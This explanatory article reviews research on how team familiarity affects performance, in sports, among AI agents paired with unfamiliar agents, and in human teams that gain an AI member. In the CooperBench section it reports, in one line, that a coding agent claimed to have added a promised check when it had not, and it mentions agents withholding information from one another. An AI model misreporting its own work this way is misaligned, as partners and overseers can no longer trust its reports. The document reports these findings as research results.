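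They measured coordination by the share of passes that reached a teammate. For each match, they recorded how many minutes a team played after the change, and they adjusted for home advantage and both teams' league positions.

When a team played 45 minutes with ten players after a dismissal, its pass completion rate was about 1.4 percentage points lower and it scored roughly half a goal less. (The published coefficient for goals has only one significant digit, so the unrounded estimate could be between 0.2 and 0.7.) Both drops are mainly the effect of missing a player. The ten who remain know each other as well as before, and they may pass less accurately because they are defending and clearing the ball.

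Injury substitutions had no significant effect on goals, but they reduced pass completion by about half a percentage point over 45 minutes. Pasarakonda and colleagues advise caution about even this effect, because it appears only after the statistical adjustments.

There are good reasons to expect a small effect here. The substitute has trained with the team for weeks or months, plays a position that everyone understands, and is a professional of nearly the same standard as the injured player. Teams without an injury usually brought on new players too, since coaches make planned substitutions in most matches, and Pasarakonda and colleagues did not count these. The study shows that a trained squad can replace a member at short notice with little damage, which is encouraging for anyone who can prepare the replacement in advance.

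Pasarakonda and colleagues also measured two kinds of familiarity. Current familiarity is the time teammates have played together in the current season, and prior familiarity is the time they played together earlier in their careers. Both measures give more weight to players who were on the field longer.

- **Prior familiarity** had no effect on passing in general, but it protected teams that lost a player. Teams with little of it passed worse the longer they played with ten, and teams with a lot of it did not.
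- **Current familiarity** gave no such protection. Passing was best when it was either low or high, the opposite of what Pasarakonda and colleagues had predicted. The calendar may be part of the reason, because everybody's current familiarity starts near zero in August and grows every month.

Neither kind of familiarity made injury substitutions easier. Pasarakonda and colleagues recommend hiring people who have worked together in other organizations, but their measure of prior familiarity appears to include earlier seasons at the same club, so it cannot show that familiarity gained elsewhere carries over to a new club. The protection also made little difference to goals. For teams with low prior familiarity, worse passing accounted for about 0.06 of the goals lost in 45 minutes with ten players.

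### New players in Counter-Strike

In professional Counter-Strike, a shooting game between teams of five, newcomers join from elsewhere. For *Individual and Collective Performance Deteriorate in a New Team*, Zhang, Muric and Ferrara (2022) collected data from 76,086 tournament matches involving 13,656 players.

They first compared players who changed teams often with players who rarely did, matching them by continent, year of debut and the prize money in their tournaments. After 200 matches, players who had been in at least ten teams had slightly lower ratings and died more often in the game than players who had been in four or fewer, although they killed about as many opponents. An obvious weakness of this comparison is that teams drop weak players more often than strong ones.

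A better comparison is between performance before and after a change. Zhang and colleagues examined 10,539 moves by individual players and 1,592 cases where a team replaced one of its five members. Players who moved did slightly worse at first, with about 0.2 fewer kills per match against an average of 17.6. Zhang and colleagues report that the odds of winning fell by 27 percent for teams that replaced a member.

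That figure overstates the usual drop. In the model, the drop shrinks as a team plays more matches, and 27 percent is the value for a team's first match. No team could have replaced anyone by then, and the comparison only includes teams with at least four matches before the change. The same coefficients give smaller drops for later matches, assuming Zhang and colleagues used natural logarithms, the usual default in statistical software.

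| Matches in the team's history | Change in the odds of winning | Chance of winning an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −19% | 45% |
| 20 | −12% | 47% |
| 50 | −7% | 48% |
| 175 | 0 | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a slow recovery. Teams improved faster with experience after a change than before it. But the study counts experience from a team's first match, not from the change, so the results do not show how many matches a new lineup needs to recover. They may also partly reflect a difference between young and established teams.

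The drop may have causes other than unfamiliarity. If a richer team hires away the best player, the replacement will probably be worse. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the team's past performance but not for the replacement's skill or the strength of the opponents. The study could also underestimate the harm from changing teammates, because teams may replace players after a run of bad luck, when results would have improved anyway.

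Even so, the loss is larger than any effect found for substitutes in the Premier League study. This may be because a soccer substitute already belongs to the squad, whereas a new Counter-Strike player may have to learn how four other people play.

### National teams

National teams bring together excellent players who spend most of the year with different clubs. Soccer national teams meet four or five times a year for eight to ten days at a time, plus tournaments, according to *Building Bridges Instead of Putting Up Walls*, an article about how clubs and national teams look after players.

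The best evidence on shared experience in national teams comes from *Quantifying Collective Performance in Rugby Union* (Saulière, Dedecker and colleagues, 2019), which followed ten nations through three four-year World Cup cycles. For each match, the study added up how many times the starting players had already started together. Nations whose total rose faster during a cycle won more of their matches. The growth rate and starting level together accounted for 42 percent of the differences in winning percentage, but the starting level on its own made no significant difference.

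But a coach who is winning has little reason to change the team, so winning may make the total grow. New Zealand won 94 percent of its matches in the last cycle and had one of the fastest-growing totals. Italy's total grew quickly between 2007 and 2011 from an already high level, but it won 21 percent of its matches. With only 30 cycles from ten nations, a few strong countries can also determine much of the result.

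Some evidence from soccer weighs against choosing players just because they know each other. Saulière and colleagues cite research in which national teams did worse when too many of their players came from the same clubs. A University of St. Gallen analysis (2010) of the 2006 World Cup linked better results to having players who had spent a long time at foreign clubs and to drawing the squad from a limited number of leagues. Players from one league may share a style of play even if they have never been teammates, much as pilots share procedures.

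Time together can also produce bad feeling. Bocconi University's *When club teammates become World Cup rivals* reports that club teammates who had faced each other at a World Cup passed to each other about 11 percent less in the following season. They presumably knew each other's play as well as before, so they may have become less willing to use that knowledge.

None of these studies compares an all-star or pickup team with an established team of equal talent, which would be the fairest test of what a team of strangers lacks.

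### Talent against familiarity

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that talent is the largest factor in the four professional sports, because the models without shared wins already explain between 6 and 28 percent of the variation in results. But those models also include team baselines, which reflect coaching, money and any lasting familiarity. In basketball, none of the three skill measures had a significant effect on the margin even before shared wins were added. The percentages therefore don't show whether talent matters more than familiarity. The importance of talent is also harder to see within a league, because everyone who plays in one is already very good.

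Online games have a wider range of skill and many more teams of near-strangers. In the matches covered by *What Drives Team Success?* (2025), at least three-quarters of teams appeared only once. *Friends FTW! Friendship, Collaboration and Competition in Halo* (Mason and Clauset, 2012) found that players of the shooting game Halo: Reach won more often with friends than with strangers, and more often still with several friends. In a model that included both friendship and skill, the three strongest predictors of winning were the team's skill, the opponents' skill, and the number of friends on the team. Alhazmi and colleagues cite a study of League of Legends in which individual skill also mattered more than how well the team fitted together.

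Some of the advantage of playing with friends may come from everyone on the team trying to win, rather than from knowing how teammates play. Halo's matchmaking system sometimes put friends on opposite teams, and these players became much more likely to kill their own teammates, who were strangers.

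## How well do AI agents work with other AI agents they have not met?

AI agents that learn by playing only with their own partners can fail badly with strangers. Language models have struggled more with collaboration itself. In the main 2025 test, most of them scored lower when they had to collaborate, even with a copy of themselves, and an unfamiliar partner often lowered their scores only a little further. The best models of late 2026 have overcome much of this difficulty in some games, but not all.

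### A cross-play table with three agents

Suppose three developers each build an agent for a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table shows how many dishes each pair of agents serves.

| | with A | with B | with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 18 | 4 |
| **B** | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| **C** | 4 | 2 | 14 |

The self-play average, along the diagonal, is (20 + 20 + 14) / 3 = 18. The cross-play average, over the other six cells, is (18 + 4 + 18 + 2 + 4 + 2) / 6 = 8. These agents therefore average ten fewer dishes with unfamiliar partners than in self-play.

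C's weaker cooking does not explain the gap, because C fills a third of the places in both averages. Still, nearly all of the loss comes from pairs that include C. A and B work well together, perhaps because both leave clean plates on the same counter.

### Agents that trained only with their own partners

Real losses can be even larger. Overcooked V2, a 2025 version of the cooking game, gives 20 points for a correct dish and takes away 20 for a wrong one. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of agents that learned the game by self-play. Across six kitchens, these agents averaged 171 points with their own partners and −17 with agents from other training runs of the same program.

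In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about what to play. A perfect score is 25. Agents trained by a standard self-play method scored 24.5 with the partners they trained with and 15.6 with agents from other training runs. They scored 4.0 with a bot that follows a system of hints popular among human players.

Agents trained with a newer method scored almost as well with partners from other training runs (24.4) as with partners from their own (24.5), but they still scored only 4.4 with the bot. Agents that do well with partners from other runs of the same program may therefore still fail with outsiders.

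Not every task causes such losses. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five driving agents that learned separately by self-play did about as well with each other as with their own partners. This may be because driving involves fewer arbitrary choices than a card game.

### Half a maze each

Language-model agents can talk to each other, so they have a chance to agree on a convention before they need it. *The Collaboration Gap* (November 2025) tested this in 32 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

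Two agents had to find a way through a six-by-six maze. Each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but nobody told them how to describe a position or who should lead. After at most 50 messages, another model read the conversation and extracted the route.

The score is how much of the shortest route to the goal the agents covered, as a fraction. If that route takes eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. Agents that end up farther from the goal than they started get a negative score.

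Each model first worked alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. About half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse with the half-maps. When two copies of a model had one half-map each, almost every model did worse than it had alone. GPT-4.1-mini could solve these mazes by itself, but pairs of copies averaged 0.39 and reached the goal in only 1 percent of attempts. GPT-5 was an exception, with pairs averaging 0.99.

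One pair of Grok-3 copies failed because the agent that spoke first gave coordinates as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so neither agent detected the mismatch at first.

Different models might be expected to do even worse together. The next table shows three models from different companies, with the model that opened the conversation listed on the left.

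| Opens the conversation | with Grok-3-mini | with Gemini 2.5 Flash | with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok-3-mini** | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Copies average 0.74 and mixed pairs average 0.75, so unfamiliar partners cost these models nothing. (Adding Claude Sonnet 4 would make mixed pairs look clearly better than copies, at 0.74 against 0.67. But its copies sometimes split up to explore separately, which the scoring software could not follow.)

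Two different costs are involved here:

cost of collaborating = score alone − score with a copy

cost of an unfamiliar partner = score with copies − score with strangers

For these three models, all of the measured loss comes from collaborating. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (January 2026) reports similar evidence from a much smaller Hanabi test. In teams made up of copies of one model, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that combined the two models scored in between.

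Some weaker models did perform worse with unfamiliar partners. In the maze, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36 with a copy of itself and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39 with its own copy, but the two averaged 0.30 together. Flash-Lite did no better with the stronger GPT-4.1 than with a copy, yet it improved to about 0.66 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which comes from the same company. *The Collaboration Gap* interprets this as a sign that models can work well with others from their own family. Copies also had 40 percent lower odds of having any disagreement than different models did.

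### Who speaks first

Which agent spoke first often mattered more than whether the partner was familiar. Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1 scored 0.82 together when Grok-3-mini spoke first and 0.66 when GPT-4.1 did. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did.

The first message tends to set the convention for the conversation. In one conversation, o3 began by defining its coordinates, giving its position, and asking for the missing part of the map. When GPT-4.1-mini began with a vaguer message, o3 partly copied that style and planned only about one step ahead.

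To test the effect of the opening, the researchers let o3 write only the first message and then replaced it with a second copy of the weaker model. That one message substantially improved the result, although o3 had seen only half of the maze. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had talked for a while helped less. A capable newcomer may be most useful at the start, before the others have settled into a poor way of working.

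### Two coding agents on one project

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation on a more practical task, writing software. Two agents each had to add a feature to the same program. They worked on separate copies and could message each other. The 652 tasks came from 12 real software libraries, and the two features usually required changes to overlapping code. To succeed, the agents had to produce changes that fitted together and passed the tests for both features.

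Khatua and colleagues compared each pair with a single agent that had to build both features. GPT-5 completed 48 percent of the tasks alone and 28 percent as a pair. The figures were 47 and 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 36 and 14 percent for MiniMax-M2. In a small trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69 percent with two agents to 30 percent with four.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but did not significantly raise their success rate. GPT-5 pairs succeeded about 28 percent of the time with or without messages. In one case, two agents carefully divided the lines of a file but never discussed what values their code should use.

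Khatua and colleagues also examined 50 failures to find their causes. In 42 percent, an agent clearly announced what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it had not. In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent said it had added a promised check when it had not. In the other 26 percent, the agents communicated poorly, for example by not answering a direct question.

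Every pair consisted of two copies of one model, so these results measure how much performance drops when agents collaborate, not how well they work with unfamiliar partners. The measured drop is probably too large, because the single agent could see all of its own code, while the paired agents could not see each other's and had to rely on what their partner told them. Khatua and colleagues contrast the agents with human teams but did not give the tasks to any human pairs.

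A later report from the same project, CooperBench (2026), suggests that this isolation mattered. In May 2026, a single agent completed 56 percent of the tasks, and a pair that shared its code through the version-control system Git completed 51 percent. That difference could easily be due to chance. A team with a leader, a shared task list and a shared notepad completed 61 percent. The report's summary does not name the model, so a better model may also explain part of the change since January.

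### Failures in larger systems

Cemri and colleagues (2025) made a broader study of why groups of language-model agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their collection covers more than 1,600 runs of seven popular systems, and they distinguish 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from a smaller set of just over 200 runs:

- 42 percent came from how developers had specified the task or the roles.
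- 37 percent came from misalignment between agents. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists examples, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's contribution.
- 21 percent came from poor checking of the result.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that these agents shared a workspace and a central program that coordinated them, so they were not really strangers. Agents that belong to different owners can also fail in ways that have no equivalent in the earlier list, such as never finding out what the other agent can do.

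Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not fix all of these problems, and that developers would also have to organize the agents better. The May results fit that view. But the game results from late 2026 show that better models can remove much of the difficulty without any change in organization.

### Why copies are not strangers

Two copies of a language model that have never exchanged a message have no team familiarity. But unlike two people meeting for the first time, they have had exactly the same training, so they may already share habits that two people would need months together to develop.

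Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied this with a simple game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or leave it off as a free signal to Bob, who wins 10 points for the pair by naming the right animal and loses 10 by naming the wrong one. She can also pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself, which guarantees a total of 5. (Either player can also stop the game for a point or less.)

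"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions. If *p* is the probability that Alice and Bob use the same one, signaling with the light is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

Signaling earns more on average than the guaranteed 5 points only if *p* is above 0.75. Strangers with no reason to prefer either convention have *p* = 0.5, so signaling earns them nothing on average, and Alice should remove the wall instead.

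Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on means cat", so when it played with a copy of itself, *p* was close to 1 and the copy could guess the animal from the light. But in a game with GPT-5.2, Gemini turned on the light for a cat and GPT-5.2 guessed dog. Each model had described its own convention as the usual or natural one. A developer who had tested Gemini only with copies of itself would not have found this problem.

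How well copies of the same model work together depends on how consistently the model behaves. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5 percent of games instead of 75 percent. It switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not use the light to tell which animal it had seen.

Even the language of the instructions can matter. Some agents matched the animals to the light by alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two copies given the same game in different languages could therefore choose opposite conventions.

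Different models share some associations, perhaps because they learned from much of the same human writing. In another small game, agents based on several models independently matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order and coordinated almost perfectly. But these associations can conflict with other good reasons for a choice. In a game with levers, one lever gave the highest reward and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-reward lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

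Models may also behave differently when their partner is not a copy of themselves. In *GPTNT* (2026), which uses a game about defusing a bomb, models on average spent a larger share of their time communicating when paired with a different model than when paired with a copy.

Chirra and colleagues mention OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in which about 10,000 agents worked together. This is impressive evidence that AI agents can collaborate on a huge scale. But those agents presumably all came from one company, so it doesn't show that agents from different makers can do the same.

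### The models of late 2026

Hayler and colleagues mostly tested models from late 2025. At the end of November 2026, Chirra and colleagues published much better results with newer ones. They gave each model a description of a game and up to two hours to write a program that could play it. The model could improve its program by having it play with copies of itself, but could not test it with programs written by others. They told each model that its program would have to play with independently written partners and should not rely on private conventions.

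Each model did this six times, without access to its earlier attempts. The table shows the average scores across the six Overcooked V2 kitchens.

| | Own partner | Partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents (2025) | 171 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 147 | 118 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost only about 5 percent of their points when playing with partners from other runs. They also did well in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players must remember and interpret each other's card movements. In the nine-card version with imperfect memory, Astra's programs from separate runs scored 6.5 together and Fable's scored 6.9, compared with 5.7 for human pairs in a small earlier sample.

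These scores come from separate runs of one model, so shared habits could account for some of the success. But Chirra and colleagues also paired programs written by different models. In every version of Overcooked V2 and Yokai that they tested, the mixed pairs beat the best published cross-play score of the older methods, and Astra and Fable did best together. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI agents from different makers can coordinate the first time they meet.

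The models might have known the games already, since research papers describe them. Both Claude models that Chirra and colleagues questioned could name all six kitchens. Astra could not name any, but it did almost as well as Fable. The programs also worked well together in two new kitchens that the researchers designed.

When Chirra and colleagues left out the instruction to prepare for strangers and asked only for the highest self-play score, the more capable models' scores fell more with partners from other runs, because these models were better at inventing specialized conventions. A strong model can therefore be a very good or a very poor partner for strangers, depending on what its developer asks it to do.

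Hanabi was harder. Astra's programs scored 19.7 with their own partners and 19.4 with partners from other runs, but only 12.1 with the bot that uses human players' hinting conventions. Fable's scored 14.9 with the bot. When the models received those conventions in writing, both models' programs scored about 20 with the bot, so the earlier low scores came mostly from not knowing the conventions.

Newer models are not always better. In the cat and dog game, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2 did.

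An agent may be unfamiliar with a partner's abilities as well as its conventions. In *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent worked with partners that adapted to it. It succeeded 89 percent of the time when all partners had the same abilities, but only 33 percent when their abilities differed. When abilities differed, its success rate rose from 16 to 46 percent over repeated attempts with the same partner, as it learned what the partner could do.

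## What happens when an AI agent joins a human team?

Some human teams have done worse after an AI replaced one of their members, including in a video game that the AI played better than almost all of the people. Other teams did no worse, or improved in one respect and got worse in another. In the largest experiment with a language-model teammate, people working with the AI wrote better advertisements than pairs of people, but chose worse pictures. The experiment used a model from 2024, so it is a better guide to how people behave with an AI partner than to what agents in late 2026 can contribute.

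### Tool or teammate

An AI can help a team without being a member of it. Someone who asks a chatbot for ideas chooses when to use it and which answers to keep, but an AI teammate has its own role and can act or speak up without being asked. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers are moving from studying people's use of automation to studying teams that include it. A program that watches a human team and steps in when it is struggling falls between a tool and a teammate. *TRIBE* (2026) is a method for spotting struggling teams early from the way their members communicate.

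*The Cybernetic Teammate* tests AI as a tool rather than as a team member. In 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. Some worked alone and others in randomly formed pairs of one commercial and one research employee. Some individuals and some pairs had a chat program based on GPT-4, which answered their prompts. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing who had used the AI.

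| | Number of proposals | Average quality, compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

Because the experiment includes people working alone, it shows what the AI and a second person each add. The AI clearly helped individuals. It may also have helped pairs, but their gain of 0.15 standard deviations could be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). Once someone had the AI, a human colleague added almost nothing to average quality. However, about 15 percent of the proposals from pairs with AI ranked in the top tenth, the highest share of any group, compared with 6 percent for people working alone without it.

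The pairs without AI were better at one thing, choosing which idea to develop. Everyone wrote five ideas and then chose one. The pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for people who had the AI.

Teams can do worse when they give the AI more of the work. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers tried to reproduce published social science results. An earlier version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Alexander, Deer and Stafford, 2025), reports 288 researchers in 103 teams. Teams that used AI as an assistant reproduced results about as often as teams without it. Both did much better than teams that let the AI do the checking and guided it as little as possible. The earlier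 version appeared in January 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

### Why a team might do worse

If a team's score falls after an AI replaces one of its members, the AI may be worse at the task than the person it replaced. Or it may be skilled but bad at coordinating, for example because it gets in people's way or doesn't tell them what they need to know. The people may also make less effort or communicate less once the AI joins. Or the team might have done worse with any new member, as the Counter-Strike teams did after replacing a player.

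A simple comparison of scores cannot separate these causes, but other comparisons can.

| Possible cause | A comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| The AI is weaker at the task | Test the AI without human partners, or match its skill to that of the person it replaces |
| The AI coordinates badly | Keep its skill the same and change only how it communicates or adapts |
| People behave differently with an AI | Keep the partner the same and change only what people believe about it |
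| Any newcomer disrupts the team | Give some teams a new human member instead |

### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Between 2011 and 2016, a research program in Arizona put an AI pilot into crews that flew a simulated drone. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the results. Each crew had a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who communicated by text. For each target, the navigator sent the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer told the others after getting a good picture. A mission lasted up to 40 minutes and had 11 or 12 targets.

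The AI, which the researchers called the synthetic teammate, had about 2,400 hand-built rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It was based on a computer model of human memory and skill learning, not on a language model.

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also describes the main experiment, in which 30 crews each flew five missions. The navigator and photographer were always ordinary participants. The pilot was the AI, another participant, or an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right time.

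| Average | AI pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

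The crews with the AI got about the same team score as the crews with a novice, and the difference could easily be chance. But this comparison makes the AI look better than it was, because in four missions technical problems made it stop interacting with its crew altogether, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates. The crews with the AI also took longer to take a good picture once they reached a target.

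Members of good crews "push" information by offering it before anyone asks, so others don't have to "pull" it from them with questions. Crews with the AI gave the fewest status updates. Both kinds of all-human crew asked fewer questions as they gained experience, while crews with the AI asked about as many in the last mission as in the first. Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the AI relied more on pulling than on pushing and did not develop implicit coordination.

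The counts support only part of that conclusion. The crews with the AI offered less information, but they also asked far fewer questions than the others from the start, so they may have talked less overall. The researchers had given people a template for their messages to the AI, because it could not understand everything they might type, and the template may have discouraged other remarks. The update counts are also totals for the whole crew, so they do not show how much of the shortfall came from the AI itself.

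The AI's main problem seems to have been working with people rather than flying the drone. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it averaged 889 points, well above the novices' 765. With human partners, it averaged 608, though technical failures may explain some of that drop.

The experimenter's crews were the only ones whose scores improved over the missions, and they were much better at dealing with surprises such as a new target. These results suggest that one good communicator can help a crew a lot, but the experimenter was also a better pilot than the novices, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of communicating well.

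### The same pilot under two labels

An earlier experiment in the program varied only what people believed about their pilot. All twenty crews of strangers had a human pilot in a separate room. The researchers told the other two members of half the crews that the pilot was a computer, and told those in the other half that the pilot was a person somewhere else.

The label made almost no difference to the team score (256 points with the supposed computer, 259 with the acknowledged human) or to the number of messages. People who thought they had a computer pilot rated it more highly as a teammate and were keener to work with it again. They also gave more suggestions (696 against 511), though the average difference was not statistically significant. Cooke and colleagues interpret the extra suggestions as a wish to control the machine.

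So the study found no sign that people stop communicating as soon as they hear that their partner is an AI. This evidence is weak, because 90 percent of the people with a supposed computer pilot later said they had suspected it was human, though the researchers admit that the wording of their question may have prompted that answer.

Researchers also cannot learn from a label how people react to an AI's actual behavior over time. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues) compared all-human pairs with human-AI pairs on a similar drone task. A team in trouble needs its members to offer each other more information without being asked. When conditions got worse, the all-human pairs did this, but the human-AI pairs offered less.

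In some of these experiments, a hidden person plays the AI, as in McNeese, Demir and colleagues' *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. This avoids the bugs that spoiled four of the synthetic pilot's missions. However, it can only show how people treat a teammate they believe is an AI, not whether a real AI would coordinate well.

### A better player, a worse team

Bruce Kogut, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Patryk Perkowski tested an AI that was clearly good at its task in *Super Mario Party*, a video game in which players have one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Kogut gives the details in a Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024).

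The 110 teams had two members each, and two teams at a time shared a screen and had to avoid bumping into each other. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams, and they played six more. In solo rounds beforehand, the AI had collected an average of 7.5 ingredients and people 6.4. Only 3 percent of people did better than the AI.

If players' solo results simply added up, putting the AI in place of an average person would raise a team's total from 12.8 ingredients per round to 13.9, a gain of 9 percent. Instead, teams with an AI collected 8 percent *less* in their first round than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and was gone by the last. (Solo results don't really add up when four characters are crowding around one table, but a lack of skill cannot explain the loss.)

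This leaves poor coordination, a change in the people, or the disruption that any newcomer brings. There is some evidence for each:

- Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance Challenges and Insights* reports that people with an AI partner were worse at anticipating their teammates' movements and bumped into them more often.
- In surveys, 84 percent of players preferred their human teammates. Kogut says that the AI made teams less sociable, which reduced people's motivation, effort and trust.
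- The 8 percent figure comes from a comparison with teams that did not change at all, so it includes the cost of getting used to any new partner.

*Super Mario Meets AI* was set up to deal with the last of these. According to its abstract, the experiment also randomly assigned new human players to some teams. When the interviewer asked whether a new person would have caused the same drop, Kogut pointed to the all-human teams that shared a screen with a team that had an AI. Those teams also did worse in the first round after the change, and Kogut says only AI newcomers caused this. That suggests the AI did more harm than a new person would, but it doesn't show how much of the 8 percent drop was specific to the AI.

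The quick recovery suggests that the loss came more from poor coordination than from reduced effort. Columbia Business School reports that people were even more suspicious of the AI after playing with it, yet the loss had disappeared by the sixth round. If distrust had caused most of the loss, the loss would probably have lasted as long as the distrust. Coordination can improve sooner, because a person may need only a few minutes to get used to how a game character moves.

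Highly skilled teams collected slightly more with the AI. Kogut therefore recommends that companies introduce AI teammates to their most skilled workers first. Good players may have had more attention to spare for an unfamiliar partner, although it's unclear from the game whether that carries over to office work.

Researchers can also rule out a lack of skill by matching the AI's ability to that of its human partners. Researchers at the University of Newcastle did this in a computer game like the table-tennis game Pong, according to Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023). Teams of two people still beat teams of one person and an equally skilled AI. The researchers attribute this to people being better at understanding and adjusting to a human partner.

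### The best-liked partner and the best score

People do not always prefer the AI that helps them score most. In the card game Hanabi, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives the best average scores with human partners at the time. An agent that learned by other-play scored 15.8 out of 25 with members of a board game club, and the best agent with hand-written rules scored 15. Pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17. Yet people regarded the rule-based agents as better teammates. (The two AI scores come from different studies with different players, so the gap between them may mean nothing.)

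Learning agents have since improved in this respect. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes an experiment in which 241 people each played four games with one AI and four with another, without knowing which AIs they had. People gave some of the highest ratings to agents based on off-belief learning, a training method that discourages private conventions, and they preferred some learning agents to the rule-based ones.

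In the same study, people gave poor ratings to some agents that had good cross-play scores, so cross-play among AI agents is not a safe substitute for testing an agent with human partners.

An agent that adapts to its partner can both perform well and earn people's trust. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) compared an adaptive agent with two others in an experiment with 119 people. Teams with the adaptive agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others. People also found it smoother to work with and more trustworthy than one of the other agents. This fits the idea that coordination is often what limits mixed teams, although agents with different training may also differ in skill.

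### A language model on an advertising team

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) gave people an AI teammate that could do nearly everything a person could. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work for 40 minutes with either another person or an AI based on GPT-4o, making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. There were 1,258 human-AI teams and 493 human pairs. Both partners could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures in a shared workspace. A prompt every ten seconds let the AI act without waiting for a request. Its only restriction was that it could not submit a finished ad.

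People with an AI partner submitted 50 percent more ads per person, but the published totals imply that their teams submitted fewer ads, about 5.8 per human-AI team compared with 7.7 per pair of people. Which figure better measures the AI's value as a teammate depends on the relative cost of an AI and a second worker.

It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to those 5.8 ads, because nobody worked alone, a limitation Ju and Aral point out. The AI nearly doubled the number of ads if one person could have made three in 40 minutes, but added little if one person could have made five.

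On a seven-point scale, independent raters scored the quality of the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher and their pictures 0.14 points lower than those of all-human teams. The human-AI teams' text also varied less from team to team. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times, the two kinds of team did equally well overall.

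People with an AI partner sent 56 percent more messages than people in human pairs, and more of these were about the task, such as instructions and plans. They made 73 percent fewer direct edits to the text, and the AI did 58 percent of the writing, compared with 50 percent for a partner in a human pair. In human pairs, a larger share of the messages were friendly and supportive.

The researchers hoped to separate the effect of having an AI partner from the effect of believing they had one, so they did not tell people whether their partner was human. But 94.5 percent of those with an AI partner recognized it as an AI. The few who did not may have been unusual in other ways, so we can learn little about the effect of the belief itself by comparing them with the rest.

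Friendly conversation was linked to more ads in human pairs but not in human-AI teams, where it was linked to lower quality. Ju and Aral suggest that small talk may not help when the partner is an AI, but people might also chat more when the work is going badly, or those who like to chat might be less interested in making ads. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right because it randomly assigned partners but not styles of conversation.

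### Doing less can be the right choice

A 73 percent drop in editing could mean that people lost interest. It could also be a sensible division of work, since the AI was the better writer and people still directed it through their messages. To tell which, researchers need to know who should do which tasks.

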